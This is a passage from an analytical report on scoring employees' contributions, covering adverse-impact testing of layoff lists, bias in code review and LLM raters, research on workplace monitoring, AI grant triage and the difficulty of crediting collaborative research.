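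Part-time staff need a more careful adjustment than dividing by contracted hours. If everybody in a team spends five hours a week in meetings, a colleague on 40 hours has 35 left for other work, and one on 20 hours has 15, which is 43% as much rather than half. Dividing by hours would therefore make the part-timer look 14% less productive. But Heilman and colleagues found falling returns on extra coding hours at Microsoft, which would make the part-timer look better. An employer with enough staff can avoid both errors by comparing each person's output with the normal output for their hours.

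### Testing a layoff list for adverse impact

After adjusting the scores, the employer still has to check who ends up on the list. In the US this is usually a test for adverse impact, which means that a rule hits one group much harder than another, whatever anybody intended. Suppose a company with 2,000 employees uses a score to choose 202 of them for dismissal, and 200 of the 2,000 have taken leave in the past year:

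| | Took leave | Did not take leave |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 200 | 1,800 |
| Dismissed | 40 (20%) | 162 (9%) |
| Kept | 160 (80%) | 1,638 (91%) |

American employers often start with the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978. Under this rule of thumb, each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The guidelines concern race, sex and ethnicity, but the same calculation works for any group. In a layoff, the selection rate is most naturally the share of employees who keep their jobs. The retention rates are 80% and 91%, a ratio of 0.88, so the company passes.

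People who took leave were 2.2 times as likely to lose their jobs as those who did not. The retention ratio hides this difference because a company that dismisses a tenth of its staff keeps most people in both groups. This company could have dismissed 54 of the 200 people who took leave, three times the rate for the others, and still have passed the retention test.

A significance test shows whether chance could explain the gap. The overall dismissal rate is 202 out of 2,000, or 10.1%, and the test divides the difference between the two groups' rates by its standard error:

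z = (0.20 − 0.09) / √(0.101 × 0.899 × (1/200 + 1/1,800)) ≈ 4.9

If leave had made no difference, the 202 dismissals would have included about 20 people who took leave, with a standard deviation of about 4. The actual number was 40, which is nearly five standard deviations higher. At about two, statisticians usually start to doubt that a difference is due to chance.

Small companies can easily pass this test while treating people just as badly. If a firm with 200 employees dismissed 4 of the 20 who took leave and 16 of the other 180, the rates would be almost the same as in the table, but z would be only about 1.6. A firm this small should look at the individual cases or combine several years of decisions.

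A large z doesn't prove that the score penalised leave. Suppose the company had shrunk its recruiting department and dismissed 120 of the 400 people there, but only 82 of the 1,600 employees elsewhere. If half of the people who took leave worked in recruiting, we would expect about 35 of them on the list even if leave made no difference within each part of the company. The actual 40 would be only about one standard deviation above that.

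The employer has to choose carefully which factors to control for. Department is usually a reasonable choice. Past performance ratings are a poor one, because if the ratings fell when people took leave, comparing only people with equal ratings would hide the penalty for taking leave. Meta's list of neutral criteria includes both job function and past ratings, so an audit of its layoffs would have to treat the two differently.

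The employer should also test directly for any factor it suspects of causing unfairness, such as taking leave, as well as the categories on its personnel forms. The Meta plaintiffs' lawyers argue that counting absence as low performance hurts women more than men, because women take more pregnancy and caregiving leave. That is plausible, but comparing women's and men's dismissal rates can miss the effect. Suppose the invented company has 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and 160 of the 200 people who took leave are women. At the dismissal rates in the table, about 108 women and 94 men would lose their jobs. The gap has a z of only about 1, although taking leave more than doubled a person's risk of dismissal.

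Holland & Hart advises employers to run these tests before they make a layoff final and to investigate any gap they can't explain. Finding a gap at that stage is much cheaper than finding it afterwards. Testing also puts some pressure on the employer, since a company that has seen the figures can no longer claim it didn't know.

### Who gets the work that counts

An employee who is at work all year can still get fewer chances to earn points. Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*. Low-promotability tasks are ones that somebody has to do but that don't help the person doing them win promotion, such as writing a routine report or serving on a minor committee. The researchers found that when a request for volunteers went to 3,271 academics at a large public university, 7.0% of the women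 and 2.6% of the men volunteered.

They then ran laboratory experiments to find out why. Participants in groups of three had two minutes in which one of them could press a button. If nobody did, each received $1. If somebody did, that person received $1.25 and the other two received $2. Everyone therefore wanted the button pressed, preferably by someone else. In mixed groups, women pressed it 48% more often than men. But somebody volunteered about as often in all-male groups as in all-female groups, so the women weren't simply more generous. It seems that both sexes expected a woman to volunteer if one was present.

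In another version, a fourth participant could ask one of the three to volunteer. Women received 44% more requests than men, and both men and women asked women more often. Women agreed to 76% of the requests they received, and men to 51%. The stakes were tiny and the setting was artificial, but the pattern matches the one at the university.

Time spent helping colleagues lowers a score based on code. In the earlier example, the programmer Eva earned fewer points in a week when she helped colleagues than in a week when she only coded, although the week of helping was worth more to the company. If managers and colleagues mostly ask women for help, women will score lower on average even if the score measures every line fairly.

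Employers can't assume they know whether men or women do more of a given task. Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues (2023) found in *Systemic Gender Inequities in Who Reviews Code* that women at Google did about 25% fewer code reviews than men, although reviewing might seem like a chore that would fall to women. Programmers tended to choose men to review their changes, and the software that recommended reviewers amplified this tendency. Google also requires certain credentials for some reviews, and men and women differed in how they obtained them.

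Whether getting fewer review requests helps or harms women's scores depends on the weights. Under a scheme like Apify's, which gave points for reviews, women would lose points. Under a scheme that ignored reviews, they would get no credit for the ones they did, but having fewer to do would give them a little more time to write code that counted. Adjusting scores for "women's extra reviewing" would have been wrong at Google in either case.

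The records used to calculate a score can help find such differences. Most task trackers show who assigned each ticket to whom, and a pull request shows whom its author asked for a review. The employer can compare how much valuable work each group received before comparing how well they did it. If women get as many tickets as men but fewer of the ones that earn a 4 or a 5, the problem lies with whoever hands out the tickets, and changing the scoring formula won't fix it. Requests that people make in person won't appear in these records, so the employer should also ask staff how often they get them.

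### Different marks for the same work

Even when people have equal time and equal tasks, a score can be unfair if the person or model judging the work reacts to who did it. *The Pushback Effects of Race, Ethnicity, Gender, and Age in Code Review* (Murphy-Hill, Jaspan and colleagues, 2022) looked for this in code reviews at Google. The researchers define pushback as a reviewer holding up a change in a way that its author experiences as unnecessary personal conflict. They could not ask every author about every change, so they used signs in the review records that predict such conflict, including unusually many rounds of review or a long time spent reviewing.

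Women's changes had 21% higher odds of pushback than men's. Compared with white engineers, the odds were 54% higher for Black engineers, 42% higher for Asian engineers and 15% higher for Latino engineers. The odds also rose with age. Differences in odds sound larger than differences in probability. If 10% of men's changes met pushback, 21% higher odds would mean that about 12% of women's did.

The researchers controlled for other influences, such as the size of the change, but couldn't randomly assign authors to pieces of code, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work people were doing. Pushback affects a score in the same way whatever its cause. If an employer counts changes merged per month, or treats many rounds of review as a sign of poor quality, an engineer whose reviewers are more hostile will get a lower score for the same code.

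Hiding the author's name from reviewers is of limited help, because colleagues know who is working on what. In another experiment, 300 Google engineers did more than 5,000 reviews without seeing who had written the change, and they could often guess. An LLM rater has the advantage of not knowing who is working on what unless the records include that information.

LLM raters respond to names when names are included. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested five language models on about 361,000 résumés with randomly assigned names. The models scored women higher than men with similar qualifications, and Black men lower than others. The paper estimates that this would change a candidate's chances by one to three percentage points near a hiring cutoff. That is much smaller than some of the differences at Google, and the employer can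 remove it by deleting the name.

The way somebody writes is harder to remove. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave language models pairs of texts that said the same thing in African American English and in standard American English, then asked about the speaker without mentioning race. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs and, in invented criminal cases, were more likely to convict them. Training the models on human feedback made them say more positive things about Black people when asked openly, but didn't remove the prejudice against the dialect.

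The study did not test performance ratings, and an engineer's commit messages contain much less dialect than the texts in the experiment. Chat messages and support calls contain more dialect than commit messages, so an employer that rates conversations should worry more about dialect bias than one that rates code.

Non-native speakers face an extra risk if the employer tries to give less credit for work that AI wrote. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) tested seven AI detectors on 91 essays from an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labelled 61% of these essays as machine-written, though they were nearly always right about essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Meanwhile, LLM raters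 may prefer machine-written prose, as Laurito and colleagues found for product descriptions. An engineer who writes English as a second language could then lose points for her own plain sentences and still be accused of using AI.

These experiments all used models that are now old, so the figures are a poor guide to what a current model would do, but the method still works well. An employer can take 300 old pull requests, have the model rate each one under two different names, and compare the results. It should also have the model rate each one twice under the same name, because ratings vary between runs. To test the effect of language, it can keep the code unchanged and rewrite only the description in the English of a competent colleague from another country.

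Even a small difference in average scores matters near a cutoff. If an LLM rater marks one group down by a tenth of a standard deviation, the share of that group in the bottom tenth rises from 10% to about 12%. In a group of 500, about nine more people would be flagged for coaching or dismissal. A difference of a quarter of a standard deviation would raise the share to 15%.

Swapping names does not catch every unfair mark, because some of the unfairness may already be in the records. If reviewers object more often to some people's work, a model that reads their comments along with the code may score those people lower. The employer can check for this by having the model rate the same changes with and without the comments and seeing whether the comments widen the gap between groups.

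### Whether managers are any fairer

Managers are biased too, which is a fair argument for scoring. In *Potential and the Gender Promotion Gap*, Benson, Li and Shue studied management-track employees at a large retail chain, where managers rated both current performance and future potential. Women received higher performance ratings than men but lower potential ratings, and the difference in potential ratings accounted for 30–50% of the promotion gap. Yet women went on to outperform men who had received the same potential rating, so the managers had underestimated them. Promoting people on measured performance alone would have produced more women managers and, apparently, better managers.

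That is good evidence for relying on records over a manager's hunch, although the retailer's performance ratings were also a manager's judgement and they favoured women. *When Can Women Close the Gap?* (Joshi, Son and Roh, 2015), which combines many earlier studies, found that gaps between men and women in pay and promotion were 14 times as large as those in performance evaluations. This suggests that much of the inequality arises after the rating. If so, replacing the rating with a fairer score would remove only a small part of it.

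Castilla's *Gender, Race, and Meritocracy in Organizational Careers* (2008) reports that in one large American company, women and members of ethnic minorities received smaller raises than white men with the same performance ratings. Managers could also give unequal raises to employees with the same contribution score. An employer should therefore test raises and dismissals, as well as the scores, for group differences.

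An employer can test an AI model's scores for unfairness more thoroughly than it can test a manager's ratings. It can have the model score the same employee hundreds of times under different names, which it can't do with a manager. But staff benefit only if the employer runs the test and acts on the result, and at Meta the people who suspected a problem had no access to the systems.

A company deciding between managers' ratings and an AI score can compare them on its own staff. It can take the managers' ratings from earlier years and calculate what the score would have been for the same people. It can then run the adverse-impact test on the bottom tenth of each list and count how many people in each group had taken leave, worked part-time or joined from abroad. If the managers' list is worse, the score may well be an improvement. If both lists show the same gap, the gap in the score probably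 comes from the managers, through either their past ratings or the work they assigned.

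## What being monitored does to employees

A scoring system may change how employees behave even if its scores are accurate and fair. Most research on this concerns electronic monitoring in general, such as software that records calls or counts keystrokes. It is therefore better evidence about the effects of recording people's work than about the effects of scoring it.

### Why scoring messages needs a continuous record

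For a yearly review, a manager writes down what she remembers, perhaps after asking colleagues and reading the employee's own summary. The employee knows when the review is and can prepare for it. An employer that scores messages and documents needs a record of the whole year, because nobody can tell in advance which messages will matter. An employee who sends 40 messages a day for 230 working days writes 9,200 a year. If an LLM rater read a random 200 of them, it would have about a 2% chance of seeing the one in which C warned that the payment page would charge customers twice.

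Many companies already store their employees' email, so an employer could score employees once a year without collecting any new data. Employees would still have to assume that anything they write might count, including a joke or a basic question from months earlier.

The content of messages is also sensitive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) ranks monitoring of private thoughts and feelings, for example through personal email, as the most invasive. Tracking someone's body or location comes next, and measuring their work, such as typing speed, is the least invasive. Commits clearly belong in the last group. Work chat is harder to place, because people also use it to complain, apologise and gossip.

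### Two reviews of the research

Ravid and colleagues combined the results of 73 samples totaling 17,512 people. Their figures here come from an early version of their 2022 paper. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples from 63 studies. The two reviews probably share many studies, so they do not independently confirm each other.

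Both report correlations between monitoring and each outcome. The table restates these as the percentage chance that a randomly chosen monitored employee has more of the outcome than a randomly chosen unmonitored one, so 50% would mean that monitoring makes no difference. The conversion assumes bell curves and two groups of equal size.

| Outcome | Correlation, Ravid and colleagues | Chance | Correlation, Siegel and colleagues | Chance |
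|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 61% | 0.11 | 56% |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 | 49% | −0.10 | 44% |
| Performance | 0.05 | 53% | −0.01 | 49% |
| Rule-breaking | no estimate | – | 0.09 | 55% |

Stress is the most consistent effect of monitoring. The effect on one person is small, but Siegel and colleagues argue that it matters because many employees are monitored for hours a day, for years.

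On average, monitoring has close to zero effect on performance. The 95% interval in Siegel and colleagues' review runs from −0.06 to 0.03. If the standard deviation of employees' output is 20% of the average (an illustrative figure), even the top of that range means a gain of only about 1%. Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.11 for performance on assigned tasks, or a gain of about 4% under the same assumption, and −0.01 for contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. Monitoring may therefore improve the work an employer watches but not the rest.

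The effects behind these averages differ widely between workplaces. Ravid and colleagues estimate that 80% of the true correlations between monitoring and performance fall in the range −0.18 to 0.28, so monitoring probably improves performance in some settings and harms it in others.

The rule-breaking figure comes from 11 samples in which employees reported on themselves or their co-workers. It covers behaviour such as working more slowly than agreed, wasting the company's resources or humiliating a colleague. Employers may also install monitoring where staff already break rules, which would produce the same correlation.

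The correlation between monitoring and stress was 0.16 in studies of real workplaces but zero in laboratory studies. Siegel and colleagues think that laboratories understate the effect because nothing important depends on the result. In one study, for example, students put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But the workplace correlation may also exist because the jobs that employers monitor most closely, such as call-centre work, are stressful for other reasons. Both explanations are probably partly right.

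Half of the studies in Siegel and colleagues' review date from 2009 or earlier, and most took place in call centres or laboratories, so they are at best a rough guide to how office workers are affected when a language model reads their messages.

### Why monitoring can backfire

Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules*, summarise two studies of why monitoring might encourage the behaviour that employers want to prevent. They first surveyed more than 100 American employees. Those who were monitored were more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, steal office equipment and work slowly on purpose. To test whether monitoring caused this, the researchers then gave 200 other employees a series of tasks and a chance to cheat. The half who were told they were under electronic surveillance cheated more.

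The journal paper on this work, *Stripped of agency* (2023), explains the findings by arguing that people feel less responsible for what they do when they are monitored. Monitored participants were more likely to say that the person overseeing the surveillance was responsible for their behaviour. For example, an employee who would otherwise have to decide for herself whether a long lunch is fair can more easily treat it as acceptable if monitoring software doesn't flag it.

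Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter a specific offence, such as theft by restaurant staff, when people know the employer will catch and punish it. Contribution scoring doesn't enforce such a clear rule. A scored employee who feels less responsible might find it easier to game the score, although the experiment didn't test that.

Employees may react worse to monitoring by software than by a human supervisor. In *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy* (Schlund and Zitek, 2024), groups of students invented theme parks on a video call. After three minutes, either a research assistant or an account called "AI Technology Feed" sent each group a message saying it wasn't producing enough ideas. Each student then had five minutes to think of attractions alone.

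In the first version, with 157 students, those monitored by the AI thought of an average of 6.1 attractions, compared with 8.4 for those monitored by the assistant. About 31% of the first group criticised the monitoring afterwards, compared with 7% of the second. The assistant had joined only to deliver the message in person, whereas the AI account was present throughout and sent it in writing. Schlund and Zitek therefore repeated the experiment with 117 students and made the two conditions as alike as possible. Students monitored by the AI still produced 20% fewer ideas and felt they had less autonomy. The loss of autonomy seemed to explain their complaints but not their lower output, so the reason for the drop remains unclear.

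Every group got the same criticism however well it was doing, and some students objected that the AI was wrong about them. A more accurate system might annoy people less. The experiments also had no unmonitored group, so they don't show whether the AI lowered output or the human supervisor raised it.

In another experiment, workers wrote longer but worse captions when told that an AI would judge them. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026), in *When an AI Judges Your Work*, paid 208 online workers to caption 20 photographs, with a $1 bonus for each caption that ranked in the top 30%. They told some workers that ChatGPT would judge the captions and others that a graduate student would. Workers with the AI judge wrote 251 characters per caption on average, compared with 229 for the others, but spent 85 seconds on each instead of 94. For a given length, their captions were worse by 12–21% of a standard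 deviation, according to both human and AI graders.

Workers with the AI judge were also about twice as likely to use outside tools, a practice the researchers detected mainly from pasted text. The use of these tools doesn't explain the lower quality, because captions written with outside help were usually better.

Pay may explain why output rose in this experiment but fell in the one with students. The caption writers could earn money for each good caption, while the students' rewards didn't depend on how many ideas they had. An employer that paid by an AI rating could also get longer documents written with less care, and would see an improvement if it counted words or documents. Almog and colleagues spent less than $12 and a day of programming to grade every caption by AI, compared with $6,480 to grade them by hand. Many employers would accept a small fall in quality for that saving.

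### Purpose, openness and feedback

Employers can reduce some of the harm by choosing why and how they monitor. The best evidence on purpose is Schlund and Zitek's last experiment, in which 814 people imagined working in telephone sales. The researchers varied whether an algorithm or a person would analyse a sample of their calls, and whether the aim was to evaluate them or to give them feedback for their own development. Participants then rated their intention to quit on a scale of 1 to 7:

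| | Algorithm | Person |
|---|---|---|
| To evaluate them | 5.2 | 4.9 |
| To help them develop | 4.3 | 4.6 |

The average was 0.9 points lower when the algorithm's purpose was development instead of evaluation. Even for evaluation, the averages for the algorithm and the person differed by only 0.3 points, which could be due to chance. The job was imaginary, though, and the participants had no reason to doubt the stated purpose. Real employees may well doubt it if the manager who sees their "development" score also decides their raises.

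Field evidence on whether the purpose of monitoring matters is weaker. In Ravid and colleagues' review, the correlation between monitoring and employees' attitudes was −0.20 when employers monitored to appraise performance and 0.20 when they monitored to develop staff. The second figure comes from only three samples, and the true correlation could easily be negative. Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes. Monitoring was associated with more stress for every purpose Ravid and colleagues could check, but none of the studies of developmental monitoring had measured stress.

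Openness seems to help as well. Ravid and colleagues compared different kinds of monitoring and found that employees had better attitudes when it was more transparent and less invasive. *Monitoring what and how*, a paper on the psychology of monitoring, cites research in which monitoring that was both covert and continuous led to worse attitudes towards the job and the employer. An employer that scores messages can't easily avoid collecting them continuously, but it can tell employees that it does so. Thiel and colleagues mention a survey in which explaining the scope and purpose of monitoring raised employees' acceptance by about 70%. The effect probably depends on the explanation, since employees who learn that the company uses their messages to rank them for dismissal have little reason to feel reassured.

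In Siegel and colleagues' review, monitoring was more strongly linked to stress and lower job satisfaction when it gave employees feedback, which is often the reason employers give for scoring. The correlation with stress was 0.27 with feedback and −0.02 without it. For job satisfaction, the correlations were −0.31 and −0.10. The gap may reflect the setting, because all the samples without feedback came from laboratories, while almost all those with feedback came from real workplaces. The researchers also suggest that automatic feedback may be too dull to help, for instance if it only shows people how much they have done so far.

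What employers do with the information probably matters more than whether employees see it. Ethical Systems' *Workplace Surveillance*, a summary of research, reports that monitoring tends to harm job satisfaction more when employers use it to punish. Performance targets may also increase the harm. The correlation between monitoring and job satisfaction was −0.25 in studies where people had a target and −0.08 in studies where they didn't, although only two samples had targets.

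Few studies examine consent, and Ravid and colleagues had too little information to include employees' control over the monitoring in their main comparison. The closest evidence concerns ClueBot, a bot that Wikipedia introduced in 2010 to remove vandalism. *The rise of the bot boss* (University of Colorado Boulder, 2026) describes a study in *MIS Quarterly* of the debates over the bot, which caught about 70% of the edits that people had identified as vandalism. Editors objected to software overruling them, so the bot's developers refined its rules, limited its authority and set up a formal way to challenge its decisions, and its error rate fell.

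Wikipedia's editors are volunteers who argued in public and could leave freely. Employees are in a weaker position, and an employee who may lose her job by refusing hasn't meaningfully consented. Still, the Wikipedia case shows that people who object to automatic judgment can help improve it.

### Where monitoring has worked

The average effect on performance is near zero partly because some studies found gains. *The Invisible Eye?* reports two field studies of electronically monitored employees. In the first, call quality was better when assessments were closer together. This is a correlation, but it fits the common-sense view that regular assessment helps people improve.

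Ravid and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 between monitoring and task performance across ten samples in which employers monitored for safety or administrative reasons. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains cut their fuel use, especially when they had a specific limit to meet.

In these cases the employer usually monitored something fairly specific, and employees could tell how to improve. A pilot who wants to burn less fuel knows which decisions affect it. An employee who learns that her messages scored 3.1 this month has no obvious way to improve unless the employer also shows her the messages behind the score. Even then, she may learn only how to write messages that score better.

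### Microsoft's Productivity Score and Meta's keystrokes

In 2020 Microsoft added a feature called Productivity Score to its office software. It let employers see on how many days each named employee had sent email or chat messages, among other measures. Privacy advocates objected, and on 1 December Microsoft announced that it would remove the names and report these measures only for the organisation as a whole.

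Removing the names made the monitoring less invasive in Ravid and colleagues' terms, because it moved from individuals to a group, but it also meant that employers could no longer use the feature to score anybody. An employer can tell from organisation-wide figures whether its staff are overloaded with email, for example, but not who contributes most. Scoring individuals from their messages requires some of the intrusion that Microsoft removed.

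Meta collects much more detailed data, for a different stated purpose. In April 2026 it began installing software on its US employees' computers that records mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes, and occasionally captures the screen. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* reports that the programme, the Model Capability Initiative, is meant to teach AI agents to use a computer as people do. Meta says it won't use the data in performance reviews and that it has safeguards for sensitive content.

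Meta employees asked how the company would avoid capturing their health or financial information, since the software can observe them using Gmail. Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer, suggested not checking personal email on a work computer. When someone asked about opting out, he replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop." Meta can't run the programme in Europe because of privacy and employment law there.

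If Meta keeps its promise, this is not contribution scoring. But employees have to take the promise on trust, because the programme's data could just as easily show who was idle and when. Meta confirmed its layoffs in the same week, and the lawsuit later alleged that it scored staff on their keystrokes. True or not, that allegation makes the promise harder to believe.

Employees can also feel watched when leaders push them to use more AI. Cawley's *The underlying approach was to shift people’s jobs toward the tasks* (2026) reports this finding from Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which covers 66 interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026), a Chinese summary of the research, gives examples. Some supervisors used AI-generated reports on workload and error rates to ask staff in real time why their efficiency had dropped. One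 executive found that employees didn't want to reveal how much time AI saved them, because they hoped to spend those ten hours a week walking their dogs.

Such secrecy is understandable. Among the uses of AI that had a clear benefit, 55% raised the company's output and 19% cut its costs, while 7% benefited employees directly and 1% gave them more rest. Interviews with one AI company's customers can't show how common the feeling is, but they suggest that an employer that scores people on their use of AI may learn less about how they use it.

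### Whether people stop writing things down

Scoring messages could make employees less candid, or lead them to talk where no system will record what they say. None of the experiments above measured either effect, so the argument relies on indirect evidence and on what employees stand to lose.

Scoring can discourage employees from posting useful messages that make them look bad. Suppose Ana realises that she has broken the refund function. If she posts this in the team's channel, Ben fixes it in ten minutes, and anyone who has the same problem next year can find the answer. If she thinks that admitting mistakes lowers her score, she might phone Ben instead. He still fixes the fault, but nobody else learns from it, and he gets no credit. A new employee with a basic question, or an engineer who doubts her manager's plan, has the same reason not to post.

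There are signs that people hold back when software is judging them. Schlund and Zitek quote a student whose exams an algorithm monitored for cheating: "I try to become like a mannequin during tests now." Staff in Anthropic's interviews hid the ways they had automated their work, and an executive at Meta advised people to keep their personal email elsewhere. The concerns in these cases were accusations, lost free time and privacy, and none of the cases involved a score for messages. People would probably have a stronger incentive to hold back if their pay depended on such a score.

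People also use private channels for ordinary reasons, such as not wanting to disturb 40 colleagues. Anthropic's staff discussed some of their work in direct messages and unlogged meetings even though they had no scoring system to avoid. An employer therefore can't assume every private conversation is an attempt to escape monitoring.

The total number of messages is a poor guide to candour because it may rise as candour falls. Employees who want a good score have a reason to post more about their successes and discuss their problems by phone. To detect a fall in candour, the employer could introduce scoring in a few teams first and compare them with the rest. If candour is falling, the scored teams should ask fewer questions in shared channels and take longer to report faults. They may also make more calls. Most of this can be measured with counts and dates, so nobody has to read private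 messages. An anonymous survey could then ask people what they no longer write.

Employers can also leave some channels out of the scoring and tell staff which ones. Thiel and colleagues recommend agreeing such limits with employees and keeping to them. Their example is Symphony, a messaging service for financial firms, which lets managers monitor conversations only as far as record-keeping and the law require. Each excluded channel makes the score less complete, and Ben gets no credit for the help he gives there. But if people would otherwise have had those conversations by phone, the score would have missed them anyway, and a colleague with the same problem can find them in the channel.

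## Scoring collaborative research

Contributions to research are hard to score because so much of the work is advice, criticism and failed attempts. Suppose an agricultural company wants a program that recognises a potato disease from photographs of leaves. Priya spends four months running 30 experiments with two standard methods. All 30 fail, and together they show that neither method will work. Lena, who belongs to another team, tells Jonas on a train that diseased leaves reflect infrared light differently from healthy ones. Jonas builds the program around her idea and writes most of the final code. It seems to recognise 96% of diseased leaves, but Omar finds that some of the test photographs were also used to train it. Without those photographs the figure is 88%, and the company lowers its forecast before promising customers anything.

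The company's records of the project would look roughly like this:

| | Commits to the final program | Messages | Documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priya | 0 (nobody merged her test code) | Weekly updates, mostly bad news | A log of 30 failed runs |
| Jonas | 140 | Several hundred, mostly about the code | The technical manual |
| Lena | 0 | None about the project | None |
| Omar | 2 | One, explaining the error | A corrected table of results |

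A commit count gives Jonas 140 points, Omar two and the others nothing. An LLM rater that reads everything would probably give Omar a good score, because his message explains what he found and why it matters. Priya would have 30 failures under a rubric that rewards finished features, but two solid results under one that rewards ruling out an option. Lena gets nothing under any rubric, and Jonas's first message about infrared makes the idea look like his.

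Priya's contribution also depends on what the others would have done without her. She saved the company half a year if Jonas would otherwise have spent three months on each of the two methods, but much less if he already distrusted both. To divide the credit by exact Shapley values, the company would need to know how all 15 possible teams would have done, but it saw the result of only one.

No study seems to have checked an AI ranking of individual researchers against their peers' judgement or their later results. The closest evidence is indirect and comes from research funding and publishing, where experts score many proposals and articles and an AI model can score the same ones.

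### How well AI scores proposals and articles

Thelwall, Pride and Osborne (2026), in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, compared AI scores for 2,267 UK grant applications with those of expert reviewers and panel members. The AI scores came from Gemma 3 27B, a medium-sized Google model that anyone can download. They had an average correlation of 0.19 with an individual reviewer's scores, compared with 0.24 between two reviewers. Their correlation with individual panel members' scores was 0.14, compared with 0.38 between panel members.

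The table shows what share of a judge's favourite tenth of applications a funder would reject if it rejected half of all applications on one score alone. The figures follow from these correlations, assuming normal distributions. A random choice would reject 50% of the judge's favourites.

| Whose favourite tenth | Another judge of the same kind rejects half | The model rejects half |
|---|---|---|
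| A reviewer's | 33% | 37% |
| A panel member's | 24% | 40% |

The model agrees with reviewers nearly as well as they agree with each other, but mostly because reviewers agree so little. A funder would have to average 13 reviewers' scores to reach a reliability of 0.8. When compared with panel members' scores, the model does only somewhat better than a coin toss. Panel members may agree with each other more because they have read the same reviews, so their higher correlation isn't proof of better judgement. Neither comparison shows which applications led to good research.

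*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) comes closer to a test on people because it uses 1994 applications to the Swedish Medical Council for postdoctoral fellowships, which support one researcher each. The best correlation between a model's scores and the experts' scores was 0.33, about 56% of the correlation between reviewers. This probably overstates the models' performance a little, since it was the best result among several models. For that result, the model was given only the titles and summaries, so it did not assess the details of the research plans.

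Those expert scores are a questionable standard. In 1997, Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold studied the same applications and found that the reviewers had favoured men and people with personal ties to the committee. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would have repeated both biases.

Results for finished articles are somewhat better. *Can ChatGPT evaluate research environments?* (2025), a study of the UK's national research assessment, reports in its review of earlier work that many language models can rank journal articles in ways that correlate positively with expert scores in some or all fields. *Large language models for post-publication peer review* (2026) reports that models with extra training on expert judgements could tell articles that experts had recommended from other articles more than 80% of the time. When the models had to grade quality more finely from the abstract,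 they were right less than half the time. Employers usually need the finer grades, because few research teams consist only of people who do excellent work and people who do none.

Most of these tests used models much weaker than today's best, so accuracy has probably improved. But even a perfectly accurate score for an article applies to everyone who worked on it. The agricultural company could use it to judge the leaf program, but not to divide the credit among Priya, Jonas, Lena and Omar.

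### The proposals that AI rejected

Funders are looking at AI because applications have become hard to handle. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that the number of grants from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder, had halved in seven years while applications rose by more than 80%. On those figures, an applicant's chance of success fell by about 70%. UKRI decided to give researchers data on up to 2,000 proposals to test whether AI might ease reviewers' work.

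CRANE, a UKRI-supported network for cybersecurity research, went further and used an AI tool to reject half of the proposals in a funding call before any person read them, as Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026) reported in September 2026. Academics objected, and ten days later CRANE agreed to look again at every application, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026). CRANE's *Securing Trust, Autonomy, and Resilience in Future Cyber Ecosystems* gives the call's budget as about £580,000, which would pay for eleven awards at the maximum of £50,000.

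UKRI's policy is to keep human judgement at the heart of its funding decisions, but it is also testing an initial triage in which its own staff can turn applications down, according to its *Improving the funding service*. Rejecting proposals early was therefore not the issue. A hurried member of staff might well make as many mistakes as CRANE's tool, but a person can answer to the applicant for the decision.

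Nobody has published figures on how accurate the tool was, but the second review could provide them. If reviewers score all the applications without knowing which half the tool rejected, CRANE can count how many of the winners the tool had rejected. An employer that drops an AI score after complaints from staff could check the score's accuracy in the same way.

Some researchers worry more about the effects of AI review over several rounds. In Times Higher Education's *New AI agents pose ‘existential threat’ to how grants are awarded*, a researcher named Rees warns that if agents write the proposals and other agents review them, funders will end up measuring "how well agents simulate what funders have previously rewarded". Human panels already have a milder form of this problem. Trattner and LaRosa's *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (2026) describes two imaginary proposals on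 AI-driven news systems. One concerns a widely used English-language system and comes with data and early results, while the other concerns a language with few speakers and would first require building a dataset. A panel can reasonably call the first project more feasible, but if panels keep choosing the readier project, the less widely spoken language stays neglected because scientists neglected it before. An LLM rater that scores staff by visible progress would similarly favour those who join projects where the groundwork is done.

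### What colleagues lose when a scientist dies

The clearest evidence that help matters in research comes from what happens to scientists' work after a collaborator dies suddenly. Comparing people who have a brilliant collaborator with people who don't is misleading, because brilliant scientists choose good collaborators. A sudden death avoids this problem because it removes one member of a group for reasons unrelated to the others' work.

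*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008 working paper; published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2010) started from a list of 10,349 elite life scientists and identified 112 who had died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, aged 67 or younger and still active in research. It followed their co-authors at American medical schools, about 47 per scientist, and compared them with similar co-authors of elite scientists who had not died.

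After the death, the co-authors' output fell by 5% to 8%, with each paper weighted by its journal's standing. The fall took three or four years to become clear, and output showed no sign of recovering. The fall was smaller but remained when the researchers excluded papers written with the dead scientist. Across 47 people, it equals the entire output of two to four average co-authors. A score based on the star's own papers would have included none of this.

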